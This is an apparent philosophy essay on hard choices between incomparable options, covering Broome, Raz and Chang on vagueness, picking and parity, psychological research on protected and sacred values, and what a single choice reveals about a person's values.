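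Starlings also preferred food sources they had first encountered when hungry, regardless of how hungry they were when they chose. How quickly a bird responded to each option on its own predicted which it would choose when offered both. Choosing between two options took the birds about as long as responding to one, or less time, whereas weighing the options against each other should have taken longer. Kacelnik and colleagues conclude that the preferences existed in latent form before the first choice, and that choosing only expressed them.

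This is good evidence that some preferences exist before anyone has to choose, but it is much weaker support for the epistemic view. The birds did prefer C to B, but that preference depended on which other signal each had appeared alongside, and it didn't get them food any sooner. Ruth's preference between the jobs could be just as accidental. For example, her last office might have been one that made any school look cheerful. If she discovered such a preference, she would learn something about herself, but not which job her values favoured.

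The starlings had also tried each option many times, whereas Ruth has only two job descriptions to go on. Kacelnik and colleagues point out that people who choose from descriptions, such as home buyers comparing location and quality, may well have to reason about the options on the spot.

### When "better" is vague

Broome thinks there may be no fact for Ruth to discover, because "better than" is vague. In a long series of school jobs that differ only in salary, the best-paid would be better for her than the vaccination programme and the worst-paid would be worse. At salaries in between, neither job seems better, and they don't seem equal either. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) distinguishes two accounts of these middle cases. If the indeterminacy is *hard*, it is false that the school job is better and false that the programme is better. If it is *soft*, neither claim is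 true or false, as with the claim that a man of 1.8 metres is tall.

Broome argued that the zone has to be soft:

1. Suppose the zone is hard. Its upper edge is presumably blurred, so at some salary, perhaps $70,000, it is unsettled whether the school job is still in the zone or already better than the programme.
2. At $70,000 it is false that the programme is better, since that is false both in the zone and above it. But it is not false that the school job is better.
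3. By what Broome calls the *collapsing principle*, if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y.
4. So the school job is better at $70,000, and that salary was not a borderline case after all.

The same reasoning rules out every other borderline case, so a hard zone would have to end at an exact cent. Since that is implausible, Broome concluded that the zone is vague throughout.

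Broome supports the collapsing principle with an example from Canberra, where suburbs are named after great Australians. Suppose Exe and Wye are the two candidates for the next suburb. The claim that Wye was the greater Australian is false, while the claim that Exe was the greater one isn't. Exe should obviously get the suburb, and Broome thought this could not be so obvious unless Exe was in fact greater.

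Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, replied with three sets of men. The first contains ten tall men, the second contains ten tall men and an eleventh who is borderline tall, and the third contains eleven tall men. It is false that the first set has more tall men than the second, but not false that the second has more than the first. By the collapsing principle, the second set therefore has more, so the eleventh man must be tall. The same reasoning about the second and third sets implies that he isn't tall.

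The example also weakens the argument from Canberra. If there were a prize for the set with the most tall men, the second set should win, because it can't have fewer than the first. But winning wouldn't show that the eleventh man is tall. An award can be obviously right because the winner can't be worse than its rival, even if nothing makes the winner definitely better.

Broome has since accepted that Elson's counterexample about holidays in large countries refutes the collapsing principle as a general truth. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he calls the example contrived and suggests that the principle may still hold in common cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker version, on which X must be better than Y or equally good, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that the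 original principle leads to contradictions but still finds it implausible. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) builds a model in which vague comparisons and hard gaps coexist. The 1997 argument therefore no longer rules out a hard zone.

The vagueness view can survive without the collapsing principle. Elson himself defends it this way in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, arguing that vagueness explains most of what is puzzling about these choices. Broome now relies more on the fact that some options in the middle zone seem closer than others to being better. He treats a vague comparison as a set of exact ones, called *sharpenings*, and counts a claim as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Ruth's permitted weights can serve as sharpenings. The school job with the extra week of holiday beats the vaccination programme at every weight at which the ordinary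 school job does, and at some lower ones too. Neither job is definitely better than the programme, but the improved job comes closer. In a hard zone, both school jobs would simply be neither better nor worse than the programme. Broome admits that a defender of hard gaps could explain the difference in another way.

Broome also uses sharpenings to explain what went wrong when Ruth gave up the improved school job for the vaccination programme and then went back to the ordinary school job. No single weight supports both switches, so at least one was definitely wrong, although there may be no answer as to which. This explanation is more helpful afterwards than at the time. Broome doesn't think it follows that Ruth ought to refuse the second switch after making the first, because what she ought to do can change with her circumstances.

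On this view, Ruth *sharpens* her values when she chooses. She partly settles how much family should count, which nothing had settled before. But Broome's position doesn't quite leave her free to take either job. He assumes that, when nothing else matters, a person ought to choose the better of two options. At nearly every weight she might give family, one job or the other is better, so neither choice is definitely permissible. To say that her values permit both, we have to add a rule that she may take any job that isn't definitely worse. The set-of-utilities model includes this rule.

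Vagueness may itself be a kind of ignorance. Some philosophers think that even words like "tall" have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If the same is true of "better", Ruth's values do fix an answer, but no amount of reflection will reveal it.

### Leaving it to the will

Raz accepts the hard gaps. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) presents his account, on which two options are incomparable when it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse, and false that they are equally good. Raz thinks that reasons often make several options eligible without ranking them. Ruth can conclude by reasoning that each job is worth taking and that the pointless job with long hours is not, but reasoning doesn't settle which of the eligible jobs to take, so she *picks* one by an act of will.

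Someone who picks in this sense still acts for a reason, unlike someone who tosses a coin. If Ruth takes the school job, she can truthfully say she took it for the evenings with her children. That reason supports the job without defeating the reasons for the other one. Of the views here, Raz's gives her leeway in the most straightforward sense, because both choices are definitely permissible.

Chang objects that if two options really can't be compared, nobody can be justified in choosing one over the other. That seems too strong. A person needs a reason to do what she does, but not always a reason to do it rather than the alternative. Broome, who rejects hard gaps, agrees with Raz here. He says that Buridan's ass, which starved because it had no better reason to go to one meal than to another, died from a failure of rationality.

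Broome objects that hard gaps leave the unlucky trades unexplained. If both of Ruth's switches were definitely permissible, she did nothing wrong and still ended up with a worse job than she could have had. He once suggested that people are partly protected by their intentions, which tend to persist and are irrational to drop without thinking. But Ruth could think again and change her mind. Someone who agrees with Raz may reply that she did nothing wrong. She lost a week of holiday, and people sometimes lose things through a series of reasonable decisions. This reply is less convincing if she foresaw both offers. Raz also needs to say whether the zone has exact edges, which is a problem for him even without the collapsing principle.

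### On a par

Chang (2002) agrees that Ruth's jobs may be unequal without either being better, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The possibility of parity*, she argues that options can also be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She supports this partly by ruling out ignorance and vagueness as explanations of the hardest cases. In one of her examples, a person compares the taste of a cup of coffee with that of a cup of tea. Neither tastes better to her, even if the tea is made slightly more fragrant. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing with both cups in front of her. Ruth's case is less clear, because she has never done either job.

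To show that such options are comparable, Chang uses a *chaining argument* about Mozart and Michelangelo. It starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is plainly the more creative artist. It then adds a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before in a single respect, ending with Michelangelo. Chang assumes that one small difference of this kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, so he is comparable with the next one, and so on up to Michelangelo. But by the small-improvement test, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative, so they must be comparable in some other way.

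Chang's chaining argument resembles an old puzzle about baldness. A man with no hair is bald, and adding one hair never seems to stop a bald man from being bald, but nobody concludes that all men are bald. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with" in the same way. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. *Parity and Comparability* questions the assumption about small differences. Anyone who thinks that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable already believes that comparability runs out somewhere along the series, and the assumption is just the denial of that belief. The chaining argument is unlikely to persuade someone who wasn't already inclined to accept parity.

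Chang's separate argument against Broome is what she calls the problem of *resolutional remainder*. If we stipulate that men of 1.8 metres count as tall, there is nothing left to argue about. But if Ruth stipulates that family counts for 0.5, she can still wonder how the two jobs really compare, so the difficulty wasn't just a vague word. One possible reply is that she still wonders because more is at stake. If a city gave free bus travel to "old" residents, people would go on arguing about the age limit after the council had set one, although "old" is surely vague.

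Chang's more distinctive claim is that people can create reasons for themselves by making *commitments*, and that hard choices, where the options are on a par, give them a special opportunity to do so. Ruth might commit herself to being the parent who is there after school. This gives her a new reason to take the school job, which may now be better for her than the programme. The reason also applies to later offers, so if she returned to the programme on a whim, she would be acting against a reason she had created for herself.

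Chang accepts that a person can also *drift*, taking one option without committing to it. Broome uses this to argue that commitment can't explain all hard choices. Even after Ruth has made her commitments, she has to weigh them against everything else she values, and may face another choice that they don't settle. Only total commitment to a single value would prevent this. He seems right, but the point limits Chang's claim rather than refuting it. People sometimes take a job half-heartedly and sometimes commit to it, and committing seems to change what they have reason to do next.

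### What reflection and experience can show

One way to test the epistemic view is to show people their conflicting answers and see whether they recognise one as right. Kahneman described two such cases to Sugden in 2015. In the first, people imagine losing either a theatre ticket or the same sum in cash, and say whether they would buy a ticket. Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then said yes for the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said yes to both. Kahneman thought that people regarded the answer about cash as truer to themselves, which would make their refusal to replace the lost ticket a mistake.

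The second case was the pair of programmes that Kahneman and Tversky described as either saving lives or losing them. People who saw their contradiction were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed to them the real one. "There are some choice problems for which the true self has no answer," Kahneman wrote. Both observations were informal, and Sugden doubts that people have stable views about which of their selves is the true one. Still, the contrast between the cases suggests that some conflicts are errors and others remain after people have noticed them.

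Convergence after practice may not be better evidence for the epistemic view, as Tufano (2008) shows in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*. He paid 200 students to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet energy drink. After tasting it, they stated how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 millilitres more. He divided them at random into markets of five or seven people. The middle bid in each market set the price, and everyone who had bid less drank the mixture and earned that price. They did this six times.

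With practice, the students' bids moved closer together within each market, but the markets drifted apart. Differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% in the sixth. The students had been assigned to markets at random, so average bids should have stayed similar across markets if practice had helped them discover what they already wanted. They seem instead to have been adjusting to the price in their market, though someone who watched only one market might have thought they were discovering their values.

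We can infer little about Ruth's choice from the experiment, because nobody has a deeply held value at stake in a cup of vinegar. But it does suggest that agreement is stronger evidence of discovery when people reach it from different starting points without seeing one another's answers. Ruth could go through her decision more than once, as the cancer patient did with his doctor, and talk to different friends each time. If she chose the school every time, she would have some reason to think that her values had favoured it all along.

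If Ruth kept arriving at different answers, the epistemic view would lose some of its appeal, but it could still be defended. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) models people who have true preferences but must try things to learn them. Trying something new means giving up something familiar, so people are less likely to learn about options that are rare or expensive. Their choices eventually settle down, though not necessarily on what they truly prefer. Careers are especially hard to sample, so Ruth may never find out what ten years at the programme would have been like, and she could settle on a choice that doesn't match her true preferences. Sugden and his colleagues found that violations of the standard theory of choice under risk often persisted even when people had repeated practice with real money. A defender of hidden preferences could always reply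 that they had too little practice.

This kind of evidence can't do much to decide between Broome, Raz and Chang. All three expect that two careful, well-informed versions of Ruth could choose different jobs. They disagree about whether "the school job is better" is false or merely not definitely true, and no experiment on her choices measures that. Her later behaviour might reveal more. If she committed herself to the school, she should count that as a reason to stay when the next offer comes, whereas if she merely picked it, she is free to choose afresh. But she might also turn down the next offer out of habit, or because she has grown fond of the children, and either would look like commitment from the outside.

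## How do absolute values differ from broad ones?

Ruth would give up evenings with her family if the vaccination programme did enough good in return. Other people say they would not cut down an ancient forest for any economic gain, or betray a friend for any sum. An *absolute value* is one that its holder will not trade for any amount of something else. Such a value can still be broad, vague or both, so it can leave room for different preferences.

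### Strict priority

In the scoring of Ruth's jobs, the school gets 8 for family and 3 for usefulness, the vaccination programme gets 4 and 8, and her values permit any weight on family from 0.4 to 0.7. Suppose she learns that the programme would do far more good than she thought. If its usefulness score is $x$, which can now go above 10, it beats the school job when

$$4w + x(1-w) > 3 + 5w, \quad \text{or} \quad x > \frac{3+w}{1-w}.$$

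If she gives family a weight of 0.4, the programme is better when its score is above about 5.7. At a weight of 0.7, the score must be above about 12.3. Beyond that, the programme is better at every weight in her range, so her values no longer leave the choice open. A higher weight on family would only raise the score required. Even at 0.99, the programme would be better once its score passed 399.

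Ruth's neighbour Daniel gives family time *strict priority*. He compares two jobs on family time and considers usefulness only if they tie. If $f$ is a job's family score and $u$ its usefulness score, then

$$A \succ B \quad \text{if and only if} \quad f_A > f_B, \;\text{ or }\; f_A = f_B \text{ and } u_A > u_B.$$

With Ruth's scores, Daniel takes the school job whatever the value of $x$, because 8 is more than 4. Philosophers also call this *lexical* priority, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then, only if those match, by the second. Giving family a weight of 1 isn't quite the same, because then Daniel would ignore usefulness even in a tie.

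Under strict priority, Daniel would turn down a job that saved a thousand lives for a pointless one that gave him an extra minute a week with his children. He would still choose the pointless job if the extra minute shrank to a second, and would switch only if the difference vanished. This sudden jump violates the continuity condition in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theory, so no set of utility functions of their kind can represent his preferences.

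Hardly anyone gives strict priority to the amount of family time. Strict priority is more believable for keeping a rule. Suppose Daniel's only absolute commitment is never to miss his son's hospital appointments. All jobs that let him keep this rule satisfy it equally. If the school and the vaccination programme both do, he can choose between them by weighing everything else as Ruth does. An absolute value may therefore exclude a few options and leave plenty of leeway among the rest.

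Someone can also seem to hold a value absolutely when she would trade it for enough of something else. If usefulness scores can't go above 10, a person with a fixed weight of 0.7 on family will never prefer the programme to the school, because even a perfect usefulness score gives the programme a total of only 5.8, against 6.5 for the school.

Psychologists usually describe absolute values as infinite rather than as having strict priority over other values. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values*, write that the rate at which other goods can substitute for such a value is infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues think it isn't clear that infinite utility is a coherent idea. It also causes problems with risk. If destroying a forest is infinitely bad, so is any chance of destroying it, and a person has no grounds for preferring a chance of one in ten million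 to a chance of one in ten. If protecting the forest has strict priority instead, she compares those chances before anything else and prefers the smaller. Infinite values also make survey averages useless, because if one respondent says that a forest is worth an infinite sum, the average is infinite whatever the others say.

### Refusing trades and being precise

A value can be absolute, in that a person won't trade it for anything, and still be imprecise. Suppose a woman refuses to be cruel, whatever she might gain. Clearly she may not torture a cat for money. But perhaps nothing settles whether keeping the cat indoors all its life is cruel, and her refusal to trade doesn't help her here because it doesn't tell her what cruelty includes.

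A precise value can still be traded off against other values. A man who gives a tenth of his income to registered charities knows exactly what he is committed to, but he might give less in a year when his daughter needs an expensive operation.

Vagueness causes more difficulty when a value is absolute. Suppose Ruth's mother has dementia, and Ruth wonders whether it is cruel to tell her that her husband is dead. If Ruth weighs cruelty against honesty, she can treat this as a mild or doubtful case of cruelty and give it a little weight. If avoiding cruelty comes strictly first, she needs a yes or no answer, because she must not tell her mother if it is cruel, and honesty may require her to if it isn't. When nothing settles whether it is cruel, she can't apply her most important value, and so can't move on to the others. She could avoid anything that might be cruel, but that would be a stricter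 commitment than the one she started with.

People with absolute rules therefore have good reason to care about definitions. Someone who refuses ever to lie, but can't bear to upset her mother, is likely to favor statements that are true but misleading, such as "He's not here just now", so it matters to her whether they count as lies.

### Kant on latitude

Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties seems to match the one between absolute and broad values. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a *perfect* duty as one that allows no exceptions to suit a person's wants, such as the duty not to borrow money on a promise you don't intend to keep. The duties to develop your talents and to help others are *imperfect*. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant explains that imperfect duties prescribe maxims, the general policies people act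 on, rather than specific acts. They leave people latitude in how they act and how much they do. Everyone must make other people's happiness one of their aims, but no rule determines whom they must help or when they may stop.

The match is not exact, because an imperfect duty can be both absolute and broad. Kant thinks no one may give up the aim of helping others in exchange for something else, but he allows latitude in how to pursue it.

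Kant adds that this latitude only allows a person to limit one maxim of duty by another, not to make exceptions to a maxim. His example is limiting love of one's neighbours in general by love of one's parents, which is close to Ruth's choice between the children she would vaccinate and her own family. His readers disagree about how much freedom this leaves. Thomas Hill thinks that a person may sometimes pass up a chance to help just because she would rather do something else, as long as she helps on other occasions. On a stricter reading, only another duty can justify passing up that chance, so Ruth could take the school job for her family's sake, but not just to spend quiet evenings with a novel.

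Perfect duties can also have unclear boundaries, even when they allow no exceptions. In a 1797 essay, Kant said it would be wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. But in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he asked readers to consider whether it is a lie to sign a letter "your obedient servant", which deceives nobody.

### Protected values

Philosophers can stipulate that a value is absolute. Whether people treat their own values that way is a matter for experiment, and psychologists avoid prejudging it by speaking of *protected values*, which people say are absolute whether or not they treat them so. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these values come from rules about actions, not just from concern about results. They predicted that people who refuse to trade a value would also show five other marks:

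- *Insensitivity to quantity.* Destroying a small forest seems as bad as destroying a large one.
- *Agent relativity.* People care about their own part in the harm, and not only about whether it happens. Lim and Baron describe a measure that asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "My own role in this matters."
- *Moral obligation.* People see refusing the trade as a duty and not just a personal taste.
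- *Anger* at the thought of making the trade.
- *Wishful thinking*, which lets people deny that anyone has to make it.

In five studies, all five marks were associated with refusing trades. This held even when participants could not tell the experimenters which values they were answering about, so they can't simply have been advertising their commitment.

The first two marks suggest that a protected value is usually a rule rather than a strict priority for preserving as much of something as possible. Someone who gives forests strict priority should care more about a large forest than a small one, and should cut down one forest if that would save ten. Someone with a rule against cutting down forests may think it equally wrong to cut down either a large forest or a small one, and may refuse to cut one down even to save others. Baron and Leshner report that people with protected values for forests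 say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would affect neither the share price nor anyone else's behaviour.

Research on *omission bias*, the tendency to object more to harm people cause than to harm they allow, supports the same conclusion. In one of Baron and Leshner's questions, an epidemic will kill 1,000 children unless the participant starts a vaccination programme, but the vaccine will kill some children. Participants gave the largest number of vaccine deaths they would accept. Across questions like this, people with more protected values tended to give lower numbers. The correlation was only −0.35, so many people did not fit the pattern. In *Protected values and omission bias*, Ritov and Baron (1999) also found that some people would sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain, which is odd if they won't trade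 it for anything.

### Taboo trade-offs

A person may also refuse a trade because even considering it seems wrong. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a *sacred value* as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary values. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against money, while a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as the lives of two children.

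In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a hospital. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic versions, he had to choose whether Johnny or another sick boy would get the only liver. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he found it hard and thought about it for a long time. They then rated Robert and his decision on scales that combined into a moral outrage score from 1 to 7.

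| Robert's decision | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| One boy over the other (average) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, Robert, a hospital administrator, had to choose between saving a boy named Johnny and saving the hospital money. Most people consider it right to save Johnny, but Robert provoked much more outrage when he did so after long thought than when he did so at once. When he had to choose between two children, people thought better of him for taking longer. Tetlock and colleagues explain this with Raz's idea that part of having some commitments is refusing to make certain comparisons. For example, someone who works out what price she would accept for a friendship has already shown that she isn't much of a friend.

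Communities also differ in what they hold sacred. In another experiment, students from political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as food and legal advice, and sales that American law forbids, such as votes, human organs and adoption rights. The forbidden sales outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but barely bothered the 12 libertarians. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to join a campaign against selling adoption rights if they had just read the list of forbidden sales, perhaps because they wanted to cleanse themselves of the thought. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the list may simply have made them think the threat was more serious.

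These results complicate any survey that asks people for the price of a forest. A respondent may feel that even considering a price betrays the forest, whatever figure she settles on. Her "never" may be a way of showing loyalty, and so weak evidence of what she would do if the alternative were bad enough. Tetlock (2003) adds in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert could say, for example, that the new equipment would save other children. This might be a trick, but it might also be true, in which case the people who objected to his decision had misunderstood his options. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) makes a similar argument about war, where a taboo against a weapon can stop restraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm.

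### Looking for exceptions

Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments to see whether people hold to their protected values when questioned. In the first, an interviewer read 13 situations to 50 students, such as buying clothes from a manufacturer that employs young children, or cutting all the trees in an old-growth forest. For each one, the students said whether it could be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. They said "never" 57% of the time overall. They said it 90% of the time about a company dumping its trash in a local river, although it isn't hard to imagine a small enough amount of trash and a large enough benefit.

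The interviewer then asked participants to imagine benefits that would make these actions acceptable. They succeeded in 53% of the cases where they had said "never", but usually kept that answer. Only about 10% of the protected values disappeared.

Baron and Leshner suspected that some people say "never" because no other available answer fits their view better. Someone might believe, for instance, that exceptions exist but people can't reliably recognise them, so it is best never to make one. The second experiment offered 50 people several answers like this. Few chose them, though 28% of responses accepted the general rule with exceptions "if we are sure enough". In 38% of responses, people still said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable.

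The third experiment combined the longer list of answers with the request for counterexamples. People thought of a counterexample for 34% of the protected values they reconsidered. They then gave up 40% of those values, but only 5% of the values for which they could not think of one. The overall share of protected values fell only from 57% to 54%, because some answers that nobody had challenged changed from not protected to protected.

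The fourth experiment is more convincing because it had better controls. Some of the 63 participants looked for counterexamples to half of the eight items and answered the other half again. The share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% for the items they had thought about, but barely changed for the rest (46% to 47%). Thinking of an exception to one absolute value apparently didn't lead people to look for exceptions to the others.

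The counterexamples people gave in this experiment are also less damaging to absolute values than their number suggests. In 51 cases, someone began with a protected value and looked for an exception. They found one about two-thirds of the time, and in 17 of those cases they gave up the value. But most exceptions sacrificed some of a good to save more of the same good, such as causing the extinction of one species to save several others. Someone who would do that has abandoned the rule "never cause an extinction", but could still refuse to give up a species for any amount of money, and so give species strict priority over everything else. Only 6 of the 17 changed answers came with an exception that involved a different kind of good, such as human lives. Baron and Leshner note that their earlier questions about omissions may have led people to think of trades within the same good.

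### Conflicts and small risks

Two protected values can't both come first when they conflict. In the fifth experiment, participants imagined that they were president of the United States and had to choose between cuts to two programmes, such as famine relief in Africa and enforcing laws against sweatshops. When both programmes involved protected values, people gave one programme priority in 53% of cases and cut some of each in 35%. The figures for pairs of unprotected values were similar, at 57% and 45%.

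Some people did find the conflicts troubling. Respondents thought it would be morally wrong to cut one programme to save the other in 34% of cases with protected values, compared with 15% of other cases. They were also more likely to say that "choices like this can always be avoided" when a protected value was involved, which looks like the wishful thinking that Baron and Spranca predicted.

Still, the experiment doesn't show that people would trade either value for something they don't protect. A mother might put her children's lives before her paintings, and her paintings before any sum of money. She can easily choose between the first two and still turn down every offer for the paintings. Her ranking has three strict levels, and a lower level counts only when the higher ones are tied.

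The last two experiments used small risks, which are harder to reconcile with absolute values. Someone may say she would never exchange life for money, but still cross a busy street to collect $1,000. In the sixth experiment, 49 people decided whether a regulator should approve a genetically modified wheat. Its possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and its benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the world's poorest countries. Baron and Leshner counted people as having a protected value if they said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even then.

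People with protected values nevertheless approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in 7.5%. In the cases without protected values, approval fell from about 86% to 34%. People with protected values were stricter throughout, but they too responded to the size of the risk.

Perhaps they treated one in ten million as zero, which would be reasonable for a single decision but less so for a policy that governments apply repeatedly. If each decision carries an independent 10% risk of destroying a species, 20 decisions have an 88% chance of destroying at least one ($1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$). Baron and Leshner therefore also varied the amount of harm in their seventh experiment, which asked about 1, 5, 25 or 125 occurrences of harms such as a child working 60 hours a week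 in a garment factory. Again, people with protected values were more willing to accept a harm when there was less of it, and they were about as sensitive to the amount as people without them. They accepted a one in ten million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time.

This last result conflicts with the claim that protected values are insensitive to quantity, but the method may have contributed to it. Participants saw all 16 combinations of risk and amount in one table, which made the differences hard to overlook, and the program didn't let them give a worse case a higher rating. They could still have given the same answer to every row, as an absolute rule would require, but if their answers varied, they could only vary in the direction of caring about quantity.

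### Finding exceptions or changing minds

Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and that many are overgeneralisations, just as people may agree that all apples are red until someone asks them to think of a green one. If Baron and Leshner are right, a person who says that nothing could justify clearing a rainforest, but changes her mind when she thinks of a cure for malaria, never had an absolute value, only a strong one that she stated without considering enough examples.

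The questions themselves may have led some people to change their answers, though. In the first experiment, the interviewer told students that some of their answers were possibly "not really protected values" and asked them to think again, which hinted fairly strongly that they should change them. A hint alone can't explain why, in the third experiment, people who thought of a counterexample changed their answers much more often than people who didn't, since both groups had read the same request. But the people who thought of one may have been less committed from the start.

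The order of the questions also had an effect. In the seventh experiment, participants with protected values accepted risky policies 36% of the time if they rated the policies first, and 18% if they answered questions about their values first. Nothing suggests that either group cared more about dolphins or old paintings. People who had just said "never" seem to have tried to be consistent with that answer. Baron and Leshner didn't question anyone again later, so it is unclear whether people who gave up a protected value would have said the same a week afterwards.

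Later research found more effects of this kind. Poliquin, in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making*, asked 76 people about concrete trades, such as jobs at a factory against species that its waste would wipe out. When people only had to say whether a trade was acceptable, 17% of protected values gave way, compared with 3% when they had to name the amount that would justify the harm. Poliquin suggests this was because the second task reminded people that they could answer "never". *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices* compared two methods of assessing preferences, and only one reproduced the earlier finding that people with protected values care less about quantity. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected how they judged a harmful decision on its own, but when they judged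 two decisions side by side, they responded to the total harm and not to whether it was done or allowed. Side-by-side comparison may be why participants who could see Baron and Leshner's table paid attention to numbers.

Some later evidence suggests that protected values can be stable. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental problems and described the same outcomes in either positive or negative terms. The wording had a robust effect on people with few protected values and no effect on people with strong ones. Contrary to the earlier studies, they also found that protected values were associated with a preference for acting, because participants more often felt a duty to protect the environment than a duty to leave it alone. A person with a strong protected value may therefore give more consistent answers than someone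 who weighs everything, even if she would admit an exception when pressed.

A person can also accept an exception to a rule without trading anything. Suppose someone says that a city must never lay water pipes containing lead, then realises that the only alternative is river water contaminated with cholera. She might make a trade, deciding that water free of cholera is worth some lead poisoning. Or she might decide that her rule was always about protecting people's health from careless builders, and never covered a case like this. In Richardson's terms, she has then specified her rule, and the narrower rule can be as absolute as the original. In both cases she would give the same answer to Baron and Leshner's question of whether the action is ever acceptable. To find out whether she had made a trade or specified her rule, an interviewer would have to ask what she now thinks the rule forbids,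 and then offer her something in exchange for doing that.

A person may refuse for reasons that have little to do with any rule, such as being confused by the question or resenting being asked it. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, tried to distinguish such protests from real taboos. They gave 248 people short scenarios, such as logging old trees in a national park to harvest organisms that might lead to a drug for multiple sclerosis. Participants rated the plans, gave reasons for disapproving, and said what savings in taxes or other costs would make them approve. Their disapproval was consistent across different ways of asking, and feelings such as disgust explained taboo responses better than the complexity of the issue did. In one of the least acceptable scenarios, a car company decided against a recall after comparing the cost of repairs with the number of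 lives the repairs would save.

Lichtenstein and colleagues conclude that even when people express disapproval in dollars, the figure is better read as an attitude than as a price. Someone who says she would need ten million dollars to accept the logging probably means that she hates the idea, and we shouldn't infer that she would accept it for eleven million. Nor should we infer from a neighbour's "never" that no medical benefit could change his mind.

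## What does one choice show about what a person values?

What people say about their values is hard to interpret. Someone who says she would never accept logging in a national park may be stating an absolute rule, expressing a strong feeling or objecting to the question. Many economists would rather study what people do. Suppose Ruth has now signed the school's contract, and her friend wants to know what this shows about her values.

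### The case for trusting choices

Ruth's friend can't see how much weight she gives to family, but he can see which contract she signed. He doesn't have to rely on her memory or her description of herself to know that, and anyone else who looked at the contract would agree about what she did.

By signing, Ruth also gave up the vaccination programme and the good she would have done there, whereas anyone can say that family comes first without giving up anything. But giving something up mostly shows that a person took the decision seriously. The gamblers in Las Vegas were risking their own money, and they still ranked bets one way when pricing them and another way when choosing between them.

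The third argument is moral. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) explains that welfare economists defer to people's choices because they don't want to impose their own idea of what is good for people. Some of them think that a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. Others want to respect her autonomy whether or not she judges well. On the second view, if Ruth is entitled to decide where she works, her friend should accept her decision even if he is sure that she would have been happier at the programme. He can do so without treating her choice as a reliable guide to her values.

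Economists can infer preferences from choices only if the choices are consistent. DesRoches's *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* states the usual minimum, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*: if someone's choices reveal that she prefers x to y, they must not also reveal that she prefers y to x. Ruth's single choice meets this condition because there is no other choice for it to conflict with. If she chose the programme over the school next year, with both jobs unchanged, she would violate it. An economist who equated her preferences with her choices could not then say which job she preferred.

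### What the signature rules out

In the model of Ruth's choice, the school job's total is $3 + 5w$ and the vaccination programme's is $8 - 4w$, where $w$ is the weight she gives to family. If her values fix a single weight and she applied it correctly, then

$$3 + 5w \geq 8 - 4w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \geq \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

If her friend already knew that her weight was between 0.4 and 0.7, he now knows from one signature that it is between 0.56 and 0.7, which rules out about half the range.

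But if Ruth's values permit giving family any weight from 0.4 to 0.7, and the setting determines which one she uses, he has learned much less. He knows that she gave family a weight of at least 5/9 on the day she signed and, if she made no mistake, that her values permit such a weight, but they may permit lower ones too.

The difference matters when Ruth's friend hears of other jobs for her. Suppose a library job scores 7 for family and 4 for usefulness, and a job with refugees scores 4 and 7. Their totals are $4 + 3w$ and $7 - 3w$, which are equal when $w = 0.5$. If Ruth has a fixed weight of at least 5/9, the library job is better for her, and her friend might not bother to mention the other one. But if her values leave the weight open, not mentioning it would keep her from hearing about a job she could prefer consistently with those values.

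Ruth's friend can't tell from her signature whether she has a fixed weight that he doesn't know or the setting determines her weight. Suppose every weight in the range is equally likely. The school wins in about 48% of the range, so in either case he should expect her to choose it with a probability of about 48%. Her choice was equally likely under both possibilities, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

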